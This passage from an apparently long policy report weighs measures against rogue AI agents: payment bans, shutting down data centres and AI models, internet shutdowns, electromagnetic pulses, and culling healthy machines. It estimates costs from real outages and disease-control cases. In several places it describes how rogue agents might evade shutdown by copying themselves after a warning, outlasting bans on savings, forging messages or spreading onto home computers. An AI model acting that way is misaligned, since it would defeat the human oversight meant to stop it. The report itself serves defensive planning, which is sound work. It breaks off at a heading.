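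Research on trading has not established how much activity bans displace. Jangirala, Verma and colleagues compared 45 countries and found that bans reduced Bitcoin trading more than any other policy. Auer and Claessens, in *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*, likewise found that news of general bans had some of the largest effects on prices, trading and the number of users. But a study described in The Regulatory Review's *Does Regulation Chill Cryptocurrency Trading?* tested dozens of major regulatory actions in six large markets and found "almost entirely null results" for trading within each country.

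None of these studies separates honest users from criminals. Brownworth and colleagues could not identify Tornado Cash's users, so law-abiding people who left when the sanctions arrived may account for most of the 72% fall in transactions. Their departure would still have inconvenienced criminals by leaving fewer other deposits to hide among. A general ban could similarly hurt rogue agents by driving away their customers, since a small business would struggle to pay an agent in cryptocurrency if it couldn't easily buy any.

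Agents with savings could also outlast a short ban. An agent with enough in its wallet for 60 days of computing could keep running through a 30-day ban as long as one seller still accepted its money, while the freelancer would have to find another way to pay a month's rent.

A narrower rule would require companies that sell computing for cryptocurrency to verify their customers' identities. It would not affect remittances, savings or most business payments, and would mainly burden customers with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents. AI agents could still forge documents or buy from companies that ignored the rule, but a blanket ban would also be hard to enforce against those companies.

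## Shutting down data centres and AI services

A rogue agent with plenty of cryptocurrency still stops if someone switches off the computer it runs on. A government or cloud company can do this without tracing the agent's money or address, as long as it knows roughly where the agent runs. It has to switch off more computers if it knows the location less precisely.

The smallest shutdown stops one customer's jobs. Larger ones stop an AI model everywhere it runs, or a whole data centre. The largest stop every chip of a certain type, or a whole cloud region, which is a group of data centres that a provider runs as a unit.

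| Shutdown | What stops first | What fails later | What is slow to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's jobs | The customer's programs and agents | Products that depend on them | Long calculations with no recent saved copy |
| One AI model everywhere | Chatbots, coding tools and agents that use the model | Businesses that built products on it; rival services that take on its users | Work that customers have moved to another model |
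| One data centre | Every tenant's servers | The tenants' own customers | Damaged equipment; the connection to the grid |
| A cloud region or class of chips | Thousands of unrelated services | Services elsewhere that rely on them; backup suppliers that run out of capacity | The provider's management systems, which face a huge backlog |

Stopping one customer's jobs does little harm to anyone else if the provider has picked the right customer. Even if a rogue agent has broken into a legitimate company's account, the provider may be able to stop the unfamiliar jobs and leave the others running.

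Withdrawing a model is also easy for a developer that controls the servers. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff switch is "probably technically trivial". McEachran (2026) reports in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that the AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced in July 2026, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic damage. But withdrawing a model could cut off every paying user while rogue copies kept running on other people's machines.

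If copies of a rogue AI were scattered, a government might want to stop every chip that could run them. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working without it. Officials would not have to search building by building, but a fault in the messaging system could stop lawful work on every chip that relied on it.

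Controls built into chips are not ready, either. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give them their lowest readiness rating, meaning that there are not even working prototypes. They see no technical obstacle to data-centre controls, such as switches that turn off the chips. For now, a government would have to get each chip owner to act, and Vermeer considers a worldwide shutdown almost impossible. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers unless the most advanced models have already spread or dangerous AI needs very little computing power. A population of rogue AIs that had escaped onto home computers would probably meet both conditions.

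### What recent outages cost

Accidental outages are the best evidence of what a large shutdown would cost. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike made computers restart repeatedly. Parametrix (2024), which sells cloud monitoring and insurance, estimated the direct losses of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion. Parametrix published this figure only five days after the outage, so most of it must be projected rather than reported losses. The estimate excludes Microsoft, smaller businesses, public bodies and foreign companies, so the worldwide loss was probably much higher.

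Combining two insurance estimates gives a total loss of $2 billion to $15 billion. Parametrix expected insurers to cover no more than 10% to 20% of the losses, and another firm, CyberCube, put the insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, as CIO Dive reported. This is only a rough check, because CyberCube looked at the whole cyber insurance market and Parametrix at the Fortune 500.

The losses were also very uneven. According to Computer Weekly, the outage affected about a quarter of the Fortune 500. It cost the six airlines on the list $860 million, or about $143 million each, but the 130 manufacturers only $36 million in total. Parametrix put the average manufacturer's loss at $6 million, which implies that only about six of the 130 were affected, so the low total doesn't show that factories cope well without computers. The cost of shutting down a data centre would likewise depend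 heavily on which companies used it.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* advises insurers against modelling cloud failures on the CrowdStrike outage alone, because the update hit companies' own machines as well as the cloud. Businesses that relied on physical computers took longer to recover. A cloud shutdown might therefore be easier to reverse, but an outage at Amazon Web Services, a major cloud provider, suggests restarting a cloud region can be slow too.

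The AWS outage of October 19 and 20, 2025 hit the Northern Virginia region and lasted about 14 and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. The first fault, in a database service that other AWS services use, accounted for less than three of those hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that EC2, AWS's server rental service, had problems for another 12 hours.

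Panto's *Inside AWS Latest Outage* explains the delay. Servers already running stayed up, but the system that manages them needed the database to keep track of them. By the time the database returned, thousands of server records had expired, and the management system got stuck trying to renew them all at once. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system before customers could start new servers. AWS gave times and causes but no estimate of its customers' losses, so the outage is better evidence about recovery than about cost. If a region needed half a day to recover when most of its servers had kept running, it would probably need longer after a complete shutdown.

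In November 2026, several large organisations had outages within a week, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. The combined losses from these separate faults therefore would not show what a single large shutdown would cost. The outages do suggest that ordinary faults would continue during a real shutdown, and officials would have to work out which failures came from the rogue agents, which from their own orders and which from neither.

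### What one company's revenue implies

What customers pay gives another estimate of the cost. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing covered in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day. Customers presumably expect at least that much value in return, so the figure is a rough lower bound on what a day of one company's AI services is worth.

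The true value could be much higher. A programmer might pay a few dollars for an AI agent to do work that would otherwise take a day. People who use a free service would also miss it, though they add nothing to its subscription revenue. A business whose product relies on a model could lose sales when the model stops.

However, a day without the service may cost users less than a day's use is worth, because they can do some of the work later or with another tool. If P is what customers pay per day, v the value they get for each dollar, and r the share of that value they recover, then:

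cost per day = P × v × (1 − r)

Suppose users get $3 of value for every dollar they pay. If they recover 80% of that value during a shutdown, each day costs about $111 million, which is less than the revenue figure. If they recover only 20%, each day costs about $444 million. Neither the value per dollar (v) nor the share recovered (r) is known, and the formula leaves out some losses, such as the time people spend setting up a replacement.

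The share that users recover would also depend on how long the shutdown lasted. Most work can wait an afternoon, but after a week or two people start to miss deadlines. By then, some customers would have switched to a competitor. If the government had shut down every similar model, customers could not switch, and each would lose more.

A 30-day shutdown of Anthropic's services would interrupt about $5.5 billion in payments, at $185 million a day, which is close to Parametrix's estimate of the CrowdStrike losses. Interrupted payments are not the same as losses, but the comparison suggests how costly it is to lose the use of whole computers. Most people who lost access to an AI model could still use their other software.

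### How a deliberate shutdown differs

Officials who plan a shutdown can choose the time, warn people to save their work and keep hospitals running. They can also bring services back in stages, which would help avoid a backlog like the one at AWS.

Warnings and exemptions could help rogue agents as well. An agent that learned of a shutdown a day ahead could spend the day copying itself elsewhere, so the authorities might warn only a few essential users, or nobody. Exempting hospitals would be risky in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, where the agent already has access to hospital systems and utilities. Officials would have to check those systems before relying on them, and may have little time to do so in an emergency.

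A deliberate shutdown may also last much longer than an accidental outage, and the extra days could cost more than planning saves. If planning halved the cost of each day, a 14-day shutdown would still cost seven times as much as a one-day accidental outage with the same reach.

### Backup power and the neighbours

Cutting a data centre off from the grid may not shut it down. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

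*Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes how data centres switch to backup power. When the grid voltage drops, batteries take over instantly and last long enough for a diesel generator to start. Some sites use a spinning flywheel instead of batteries. After a brief disturbance, many data centres return to the grid automatically. Others count the disturbances and, typically after three in a minute, stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand.

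On July 10, 2024, equipment failed on a power line and caused six faults in 82 seconds. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power, and about 1,260 megawatts of that demand stayed off the grid for hours. A larger event followed in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, according to PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States. Another line failed, and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused more data centres to disconnect, bringing the total to about 3,800 megawatts.

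These data centres disconnected themselves from a grid that could have kept supplying them. The events show that backup systems can take over at many large sites at once and run for hours, but not how long the sites would last without new fuel. To stop a site with generators, officials would have to cut its grid power and also block fuel deliveries or send someone inside to switch the generators off.

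If a utility can cut power to a data centre only by shutting off a line it shares with homes and shops, those homes and shops lose power while the data centre runs on diesel. Switching off several large sites at once could disturb the wider grid, because a sudden drop in demand raises voltage and frequency, which can damage equipment. In the July 2026 event, PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes and reported no significant reliability problems. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* describes lights flickering in homes from Washington to Chicago when a data centre disconnected from PJM's grid. In a planned cut, operators could reduce generation beforehand and avoid some of the disturbance.

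The generators also pollute the air. When a Virginia data centre lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July 2026, it ran on diesel, and Axios' *Future of Energy* reports that residents complained of noise and burning lungs. That site was off the grid, so cutting grid power would not have shut it down. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply. They have about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, though some have been delayed.

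Backup power sometimes fails. Malik (2026), in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, reports that rapid swings in demand are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems. A power cut might therefore stop a data centre with worn equipment, but officials could not rely on this happening.

The US has so far used emergency powers over data centres to free up electricity for homes while the centres keep running on backup power. During a winter storm in early 2026, the energy secretary let grid operators tell data centres to turn on their backup generators, according to Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026). An October order described by Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, also authorised a power distributor to direct large users to backup power if needed.

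If the data centre's operator cooperates, staff can switch off the right machines without affecting other tenants or the neighbourhood. Cutting grid power is useful mainly when the operator refuses or can't be reached, and then nobody inside is likely to turn off the backup generators.

### Services that cannot stop

Switching off a machine may not stop the activity it was part of. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an off switch works when people can spot the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a greater hazard. These conditions often hold for a single model on known servers, but are less likely to hold when several systems act on one another's outputs or when essential services depend on the system.

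Suppose an AI system orders medicines for a group of hospitals, and a rogue agent has been changing the orders. Switching off the system would prevent new false orders, but suppliers would still deliver the ones already placed, and the hospitals would have no quick way to order what they need. Managers with the authority and technical means to stop the system might still hesitate, because nobody remembers how to order medicines without it.

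Sienicki and Sienicki's argument is conceptual. They don't measure how many services depend on AI in this way, and they don't consider the problem inevitable. The dependence seems to be growing, at least in government. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) says AI systems that work without human oversight are rapidly becoming part of US government, defence and infrastructure, and warns that interruptions at data centres could put vital national functions at risk.

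One response is to make the data centres more reliable, with more backup power and duplicate sites. But these improvements would also make a rogue agent running there harder to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki note that extra capacity preserves a service during a shutdown only if it is independent of whatever has gone wrong. A second copy of a compromised system would have to be shut down too.

### Lowering the price beforehand

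Sienicki and Sienicki suggest three ways to make a shutdown less damaging: independent fallback systems, people who still know how to do the work, and tested procedures for switching between them.

A fallback supplier can keep a business running when one model or data centre stops, but only if it doesn't depend on the same infrastructure. Two AI services might rent servers in the same cloud region, for example. If they use the same class of chips, a shutdown of that class could stop both wherever their servers are. Fallback suppliers also have limited capacity, so if every customer of a large AI company switched to its rivals at once, many would have to wait.

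Manual operation doesn't have this weakness, but it is slower, and staff lose skills they don't practise. It suits tasks that a few people can do for a short time, such as ordering critical medicines by telephone. It would be much less help to a company that relies on AI agents to answer thousands of customers an hour. Such a company could instead decide beforehand which work to drop.

Priority lists apply the same idea to a whole cloud or country. A provider could restore hospitals and emergency services first, then payroll and food distribution, and less urgent users last. The list would also need to include the hospitals' suppliers. Barnett and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which the authorities let chips run only approved work that they can verify. Verification matters because a rogue agent would try to get its own work approved.

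Rehearsals can uncover dependencies that nobody had listed. Akamai, which sells competing cloud services, reported that during the AWS outage, companies found that their written procedures for manually switching to backups depended on AWS tools that were also down. A company could have discovered this in an afternoon by blocking its own access to those tools and trying to follow the procedures. Exercises on live systems can themselves cause outages, so it makes sense to start with less important services.

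Preparing for a shutdown costs money, but it also protects against ordinary outages. Suppose a company loses $500,000 for each day without its AI service, and a fallback that keeps 60% of the work going costs $200,000 a year. The fallback saves $300,000 for each day of disruption, so it pays for itself if the company expects at least 16 hours of disruption a year. One ordinary outage as long as the one at AWS would account for most of those hours.

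Preparing for a shutdown is harder to justify for small businesses, because a second supplier or a rehearsal can cost a company with ten employees almost as much as one with a hundred. Without help, small businesses would be the least prepared for a shutdown, and they are also the least able to absorb one. Governments could pay for shared fallback services or require cloud companies to test them.

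## Cutting off the internet and destroying electronics

If copies of a rogue AI were running in dozens of countries, shutting down data centres one at a time would leave most copies untouched. Two proposals, both more extreme, would try to reach them all at once. One is to shut down the global internet so that the copies could no longer spread or work together. The other is to explode nuclear weapons in space, producing an electromagnetic pulse that could destroy electronics and power equipment over huge areas. Vermeer (2025) assessed both for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, choosing options that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice.

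### Four conditions for using an electromagnetic pulse

An electromagnetic pulse causes sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. Some devices need only a restart afterwards, while others never work again. Vermeer argues that using a pulse against a rogue AI would make sense only under four conditions.

An electromagnetic pulse would have to disable the computers running the rogue AI. Ordinary building materials weaken the pulse, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded, so the only way to know how many computers it would disable is to set one off. It might damage power lines more than computers, but data centres with working backup generators could keep running without the grid.

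The United States would also need enough weapons to affect the whole world. Each explosion produces a strong pulse over a relatively small area, and Vermeer expects that worldwide coverage would probably take hundreds of explosions.

Even a pulse that worked would help only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity's ability to survive and respond. People would need electricity, computers and telephones to find any remaining copies. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might recover first. Vermeer says that crippling humanity's own infrastructure would then be "extremely counterproductive".

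Finally, the pulse must not provoke nuclear retaliation. It would look like the start of a nuclear attack to other nuclear powers, and Vermeer thinks even partner nations might strike back. The United States could explain its plan beforehand, but other governments would have to believe it, which might be difficult if the AI could forge messages.

Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions would hold, especially for a worldwide pulse. If officials knew where the AI was running, they could cut power to those data centres or that region, with less damage and less risk of war. A power cut is also easier to reverse. After a pulse, people would have to replace the destroyed equipment, and the factories that make it need electricity too.

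### What a worldwide internet shutdown would achieve

A global internet shutdown would contain a rogue AI but not eradicate it. Each copy would keep running on its own machine until people found and removed it. Vermeer points out that they would have to coordinate this work without the internet. They could not easily share attack logs, send out software fixes or ask a foreign company to check its servers. During a shutdown, Hugging Face's responders could have switched to an open-weight model only if they had already downloaded one.

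The shutdown would probably also be incomplete. The internet has so many duplicate connections, including satellites and private cables, that Vermeer doubts anyone could cut them all. A partial shutdown might hinder people more than the AI, because the AI could manage without domain names much more easily than people could.

An internet shutdown would cut connections that industrial control systems, banks, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces rely on. These losses would continue until responders had removed nearly every copy of the rogue AI. Vermeer suggests combining measures, for instance first releasing AI programs that hunt the rogue copies, then shutting down the internet to limit the spread of any that remain. Such programs are still speculative, and their developers might lose control of them too.

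### How researchers estimate the cost of national shutdowns

Governments have often shut down the internet in their own countries, usually to suppress protests, control information or stop students cheating in exams. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* estimates the annual cost of these shutdowns. Top10VPN is a VPN review site that campaigns against shutdowns, so it has an interest in high figures.

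| Year | Shutdowns | Total hours | Estimated cost | Costliest country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 134 | 19,207 | $8.07 billion | Iraq ($2.3 billion) |
| 2020 | 93 | 27,165 | $4.01 billion | India ($2.8 billion) |
| 2021 | 51 | 34,595 | $5.62 billion | Myanmar ($2.8 billion) |
| 2022 | 114 | 46,788 | $24.61 billion | Russia ($21.59 billion) |
| 2023 | 196 | 58,807 | $9.13 billion | Russia ($4.02 billion) |
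| 2024 | 167 | 70,451 | $7.69 billion | Pakistan ($1.62 billion) |
| 2025 | 212 | 120,095 | $19.7 billion | Russia ($11.9 billion) |

The hours rose every year but the cost did not, because an hour offline costs far more in a large economy than in a small one. Full blackouts made up less than half of the hours in 2025, and the rest were mostly blocks on social media and severe slowdowns. Some of Top10VPN's largest estimates are also rough. Russia let only the first 16 kilobytes or so of many Western websites load, and Top10VPN calls its $3.73 billion estimate of the cost a "high-level approximation".

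Top10VPN gets its figures from a free online calculator, NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool*. NetBlocks, which monitors internet outages, describes the results as "rough estimates". One of the calculator's methods comes from a 2016 Brookings Institution report that examined 81 short shutdowns. According to Advocacy Assembly's *Unveiling the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, this method estimates the effect on GDP from factors such as how long a shutdown lasts and how many people it affects. In November 2021, NetBlocks updated the calculator with economic data from 2020. It also began assuming that the digital economies of G20 countries had grown by 10% a year since the original figures. At that rate, the assumed size of a digital economy more than doubles in eight years.

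In *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns*, an article for the nonprofit Internet Society, Kreitem calls the calculator's estimate a "best-effort assessment" that researchers can later compare with actual losses, such as those of telecoms companies. Governments tend to cut the internet during unrest, which also damages the economy, so comparing economic output before and after a shutdown would wrongly count the damage from the unrest as part of the shutdown's cost. The Internet Society has since built its own calculator, NetLoss, to address this problem, which simpler methods ignore.

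NetLoss works in two steps, as the Internet Society (2025) explains. It first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and other recent shutdowns. It then estimates how GDP, unemployment and foreign investment change with the predicted shutdowns. The result is a coefficient, δ, for the effect of one day offline, which goes into this formula:

loss = δ × 100 × output per day × days × type share

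The type share is the proportion of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type. In the Internet Society's example, a 10-day total shutdown in India in 2021 comes to:

0.0000085 × 100 × ($10.19 trillion / 365) × 10 × 0.35 ≈ $83 million

That is only about 0.03% of what India produced in ten days, which seems very low for a total shutdown. One reason is the type share, which cuts the estimate by almost two-thirds even though the cost of one shutdown shouldn't depend on how many similar ones happened that year. NetLoss also makes the questionable assumption that elections affect the economy only by making shutdowns more likely, but investors may hold back until they know the result. The second step doesn't appear to control for conflict, so the estimate may include some of the damage from unrest.

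The NetLoss formula also assigns the same cost to the tenth day offline as to the first. But later days may cost less as people find substitutes, or more as stocks of medicine and cash run out. There is little evidence either way for whole countries. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) reports that 83.1% of national shutdowns lasted a day or less and the longest lasted 102 days.

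### Afghanistan's 48 hours offline

On September 29, 2025, the Taliban shut down Afghanistan's internet and mobile phone services for 48 hours without warning the public. Cloudflare's traffic from the country dropped to zero (Belson, 2025, *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*).

*Internet and phone outage update*, in the newsletter afghandigest, reported that during the Taliban's internet shutdown in Afghanistan, the central bank lost its links with private banks and cash machines stopped working while crowds gathered to withdraw money. Kabul airport had no flights on September 30, according to The New Arab's *UN calls for Taliban to restore internet as Afghanistan goes dark*. The UN's aid coordinator warned in UN News' *Taliban internet blackout leaves Afghans in limbo while needs surge* (2025) that the shutdown would also affect medical supplies and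 vaccinations.

The clearest evidence of harm to patients is in *Out of reach* (2025), for which the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) interviewed 111 people. Health workers in three provinces attributed the deaths of nine babies and children to the shutdown. In Badghis, five malnourished children died on the first night because an understaffed hospital couldn't call in its doctors. Three died in Zabul because staff couldn't ask the patients' families to fetch blood. In Laghman, a hospital's ambulance had broken down and nobody could call for another, so a woman with severe bleeding waited for hours and her baby died. These are individual accounts, and UNAMA did not try to estimate deaths across the country.

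The authorities lost communications too. Police resorted to high-frequency radio and motorcycle messengers. The Taliban gave no reason for the shutdown, and rumours spread that American troops had landed or that there had been a coup. A government fighting a rogue AI would also struggle to explain itself to people it had just disconnected.

Afghanistan is a poor guide to the financial cost for a richer country, where far more of the economy is online. Richer countries may also have more backup equipment, such as satellite phones and hospital radios. Because Afghans lost ordinary phone calls as well, an internet shutdown that left the phone network running would probably be less deadly. The Taliban also had a milder option, since they had restored some connections in Kandahar earlier that month, beginning with banks, customs offices and other key government offices. A government could make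 similar exemptions during an AI emergency if it could keep rogue agents from using the exempted connections.

### Iran's 88-day shutdown

Iran cut off the internet nationwide on January 8, 2026, during protests. According to Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026), a second shutdown ran from February 28 to May 26, a period that included American and Israeli air strikes. It lasted 88 days, according to Amjadi's *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (2026).

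Iran's communications minister acknowledged direct losses and falling revenue in the digital economy, according to MTV Lebanon's *وزير الاتصالات الإيرانية*. The shutdown's effect on the wider economy is hard to separate from the war's, especially for hospitals and flights, which air strikes would have disrupted anyway.

Iran is more useful as evidence of how much can get through a long shutdown. According to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026), internet traffic stayed below 1% of its earlier level, while Bitcoin activity fell to roughly 20% of normal near the start but passed 75% by the end. The data don't show whether ordinary households could reach their wallets, and people with special access may have made many of the payments. Still, a payment needs very little data, and so would a short message between two copies of a rogue AI.

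Satellite internet could make shutdowns harder still. In September 2026, an Iranian deputy communications minister said that if the satellite service Starlink became widespread, the government could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead. Other governments could face the same choice if rogue agents had access to satellite terminals, and a power cut would do much more harm than an internet shutdown.

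### Why national costs do not scale to the world

Applying a national estimate to the whole world gives absurd results. The world economy produces roughly $300 billion a day. With the coefficient from the Internet Society's Indian example, and no reduction for type share, a worldwide shutdown would cost about $255 million a day. Parametrix estimated that the Fortune 500 lost $5.4 billion, about twenty times as much, in the CrowdStrike outage, when the internet kept working.

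One reason for the mismatch is that a country that goes offline can still get help from outside. AFP's *Error 404* (2025) describes Afghans travelling to border towns to pick up phone signals from Iran and Pakistan. Aid agencies abroad could keep planning deliveries, foreign banks still had their records, and everything outside Afghanistan was working when the connection returned. But some outside help was out of reach. According to UNAMA's interviews, a hospital in Mazar-e-Sharif could not repair its X-ray machine because the technician who supported it remotely was in Pakistan. In a worldwide shutdown, every hospital that relied on a distant technician would have this problem, and nobody could get a signal by travelling to a border town.

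A worldwide shutdown would also disrupt suppliers everywhere at once. Suppose a factory needs parts from 20 suppliers and has to stop if any one part is missing. If one supplier's country goes offline, the factory can order that part elsewhere, but in a worldwide shutdown the alternative suppliers are offline too. Even if each supplier still had an independent 95% chance of delivering in a given week, there would be only about a 36% chance that all 20 delivered. The factory's own customers would then run short, including some that make parts for other suppliers.

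Some national losses would cancel out in a global total because they are gains for another country. If an Indian software company loses a contract to a Polish rival during a shutdown in India, India is worse off, but the world as a whole may not be. In a worldwide shutdown, neither company could do the work. Correcting for these transfers would lower a sum of national estimates, but probably by much less than the failure of outside help and supply chains would raise it.

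### Which threats could justify the cost

Vermeer considers these measures only for an AI that has spread around the world, or is likely to, and that poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and the survival of the US government. Such an AI might control important physical systems, survive without people to maintain its hardware, and have goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale. A population of agents that stole money and rented servers would not qualify, even if it became a costly nuisance, and neither would the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

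An AI that met this standard would also be unusually hard to stop this way. If it could maintain its own machines and control robots, it might outlast a power failure that left people helpless. An AI clever enough to threaten humanity could probably also find connections that a shutdown had missed. Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work even if the threat is clear and the authorities accept enormous collateral damage.

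Even a small reduction in the chance of extinction might justify a measure that kills many people. Suppose an electromagnetic pulse would kill 40 million people and the AI threatened all 8 billion. Counting only people alive today, the pulse would be worth using if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. But a pulse that started a nuclear war, or crippled people more than the AI, could raise that chance. Officials would first need to know whether the pulse would lower the risk at all, and only then how much.

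Governments would also have to decide quickly whether the threat was real. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which a simulated US National Security Council faced a global cyberattack by rogue agents and had to work out what it meant for national security. If a government wrongly concluded that such an attack threatened everyone's survival, a pulse or a worldwide shutdown could do far more damage than the agents. Vermeer recommends that countries plan together before a crisis, so that they could respond quickly with coordinated local and national measures and no government would have to try to disconnect the world alone.

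## Destroying healthy hosts to stop a spread

A government could also try to stop a rogue AI population from spreading by shutting down every machine close to a known copy, including those that show no sign of an agent. Farm vets and plant inspectors have long used a similar method, pre-emptive culling, which destroys healthy-looking animals or plants around a known infection.

Disease control programmes destroy healthy hosts because an infection can spread before anyone sees it. Cunniffe, Stutt and colleagues (2015) modelled citrus canker, a bacterial disease of citrus trees, in *Optimising and Communicating Options for the Control of Invasive Plant Disease*. On average, a tree can infect others about 10 days after catching the disease but shows no symptoms for about 110 days. By the time an inspector finds a sick tree, it may therefore have been able to infect its neighbours for more than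 three months.

Epidemiologists call any animal or plant that can carry an infection a host. For a rogue AI, a host is a machine or account on which an agent could run. Officials who order a cull know beforehand that most of the hosts destroyed will probably be uninfected, so the healthy hosts lost are not detector errors.

### When a cull saves more than it destroys

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new cases that each case causes. Suppose officials destroy k neighbours around each case they find, and that this prevents a share c of the next cases. Some of those neighbours already carry the infection, and others would have caught it later. Each case then leads to R × (1 − c) new ones. If that is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and the total loss from one initial case is about:

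hosts lost = (1 + k) / (1 − R × (1 − c))

Suppose a cull destroys five healthy neighbours for each infected host (k = 5) and prevents half of new infections (c = 50%). Its effect then depends on R, the average number of hosts each infected host would infect without a cull. If R is 0.5, the outbreak would end by itself after about two hosts were lost, and the cull raises the loss to eight. If R is 1.5, the outbreak would keep growing without a cull, but with one it ends after about 24 hosts are lost. If R is 3, cases still grow by half in each round of infection, and the cull destroys five healthy neighbours for each one. The cull therefore reduces total losses once R passes about 0.9, but it can't end the outbreak once R reaches 2.

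Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, found the same pattern when they simulated this highly contagious livestock virus in different British counties. When an outbreak began in Cumbria, where livestock are dense, culling neighbouring farms cut the average loss from 9,207 farms to 6,018. In Surrey, where livestock are sparse, it raised the loss from 30 farms to 32. They conclude that culling too little is a far greater risk than culling too much. However, they count only farms and days, and leave out the effect on farmers' willingness to cooperate next time.

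Cunniffe and colleagues simulated disease among 2,000 garden trees in a two-kilometre square and found that destroying everything within 159 metres of a detected case lost the fewest trees, typically 132. A larger radius destroyed healthy trees unnecessarily, and a smaller one missed infected trees. The longest campaigns, at about 3,200 days, came from a radius of 63 metres, which slowed the disease without stopping it. The public may therefore find a cull that is too small the hardest to tolerate, because it goes on destroying healthy trees for years. Starting late also greatly increased the losses. If 2.5% of the trees were infected when control began, even the best radius meant removing about 80% of all the trees.

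### Britain's contiguous cull

In 2001, foot-and-mouth disease infected 2,026 British farms. Officials culled the livestock on those farms and on another 8,570 where nobody had confirmed the disease. From March 27 they aimed to kill the animals on each infected farm within 24 hours and on every adjoining farm within 48 hours. They rarely met these targets, and a month later they began to exempt some cattle and rare breeds.

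The campaign to control foot-and-mouth disease in the UK in 2001 killed 4.2 million animals, according to *Parallels, differences and lessons*, which compares the epidemic with Covid-19. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* cites losses of £6.5 billion to farming, the food chain and tourism. The epidemic was over by the end of September, but later research cited by Tildesley and colleagues suggests that as few as several per cent of the farms culled pre-emptively were infected.

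Tildesley and colleagues simulated the epidemic with different rules for adjoining farms. The real epidemic lasted 220 days and led to the loss of 10,598 farms.

| Rule for farms near an infected one | Average farms lost | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| No cull of adjoining farms | 13,145 | 346 |
| Cull some, choosing those at lowest risk | 11,405 | 234 |
| Cull some, chosen at random | 10,413 | 208 |
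| Cull some, choosing those at highest risk | 9,287 | 191 |
| Cull all adjoining farms | 9,223 | 195 |
| Cull every farm within 0.8 km instead | 11,125 | 137 |

Even a poorly targeted cull did better than none. The actual cull was poorly targeted because it concentrated on small sheep farms, although the disease mostly struck farms with cattle. Tildesley and colleagues estimate that this led to the loss of an extra 1,000 to 2,000 farms. The last row also shows that the quickest way to end an outbreak isn't always the one that spares the most hosts.

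These results are not an independent check on the policy, because the study adapted a model that researchers had built during the epidemic, and Matt Keeling worked on both. The ranges of outcomes with and without the cull also overlap. The epidemic's relative growth rate declined over time, so some of the slowdown may have come from the ban on moving livestock, which began three days after the first confirmed case.

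The models were controversial from the start. According to *Parallels, differences and lessons*, the public saw every rise in cases as a failure to act firmly, although no measure could show results for at least one incubation period. *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of how scientists handle uncertainty in such models, quotes the reply that David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, gave to a parliamentary inquiry: "Please do not say it is just a computer model." King argued that the models incorporated lessons from this particular outbreak.

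King had a point about the overall course of the epidemic, but a farmer would have wanted to know about their own farm. *The performance of approximations of farm contiguity* reports that a 2001 model captured the regional pattern well but identified only about 12% of the farms that became cases. Such a model can support a national policy without showing that any particular herd needed to be culled. A government that relied on a model to shut down servers would have the same difficulty justifying the decision to each owner.

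### Florida's 1,900-foot rule

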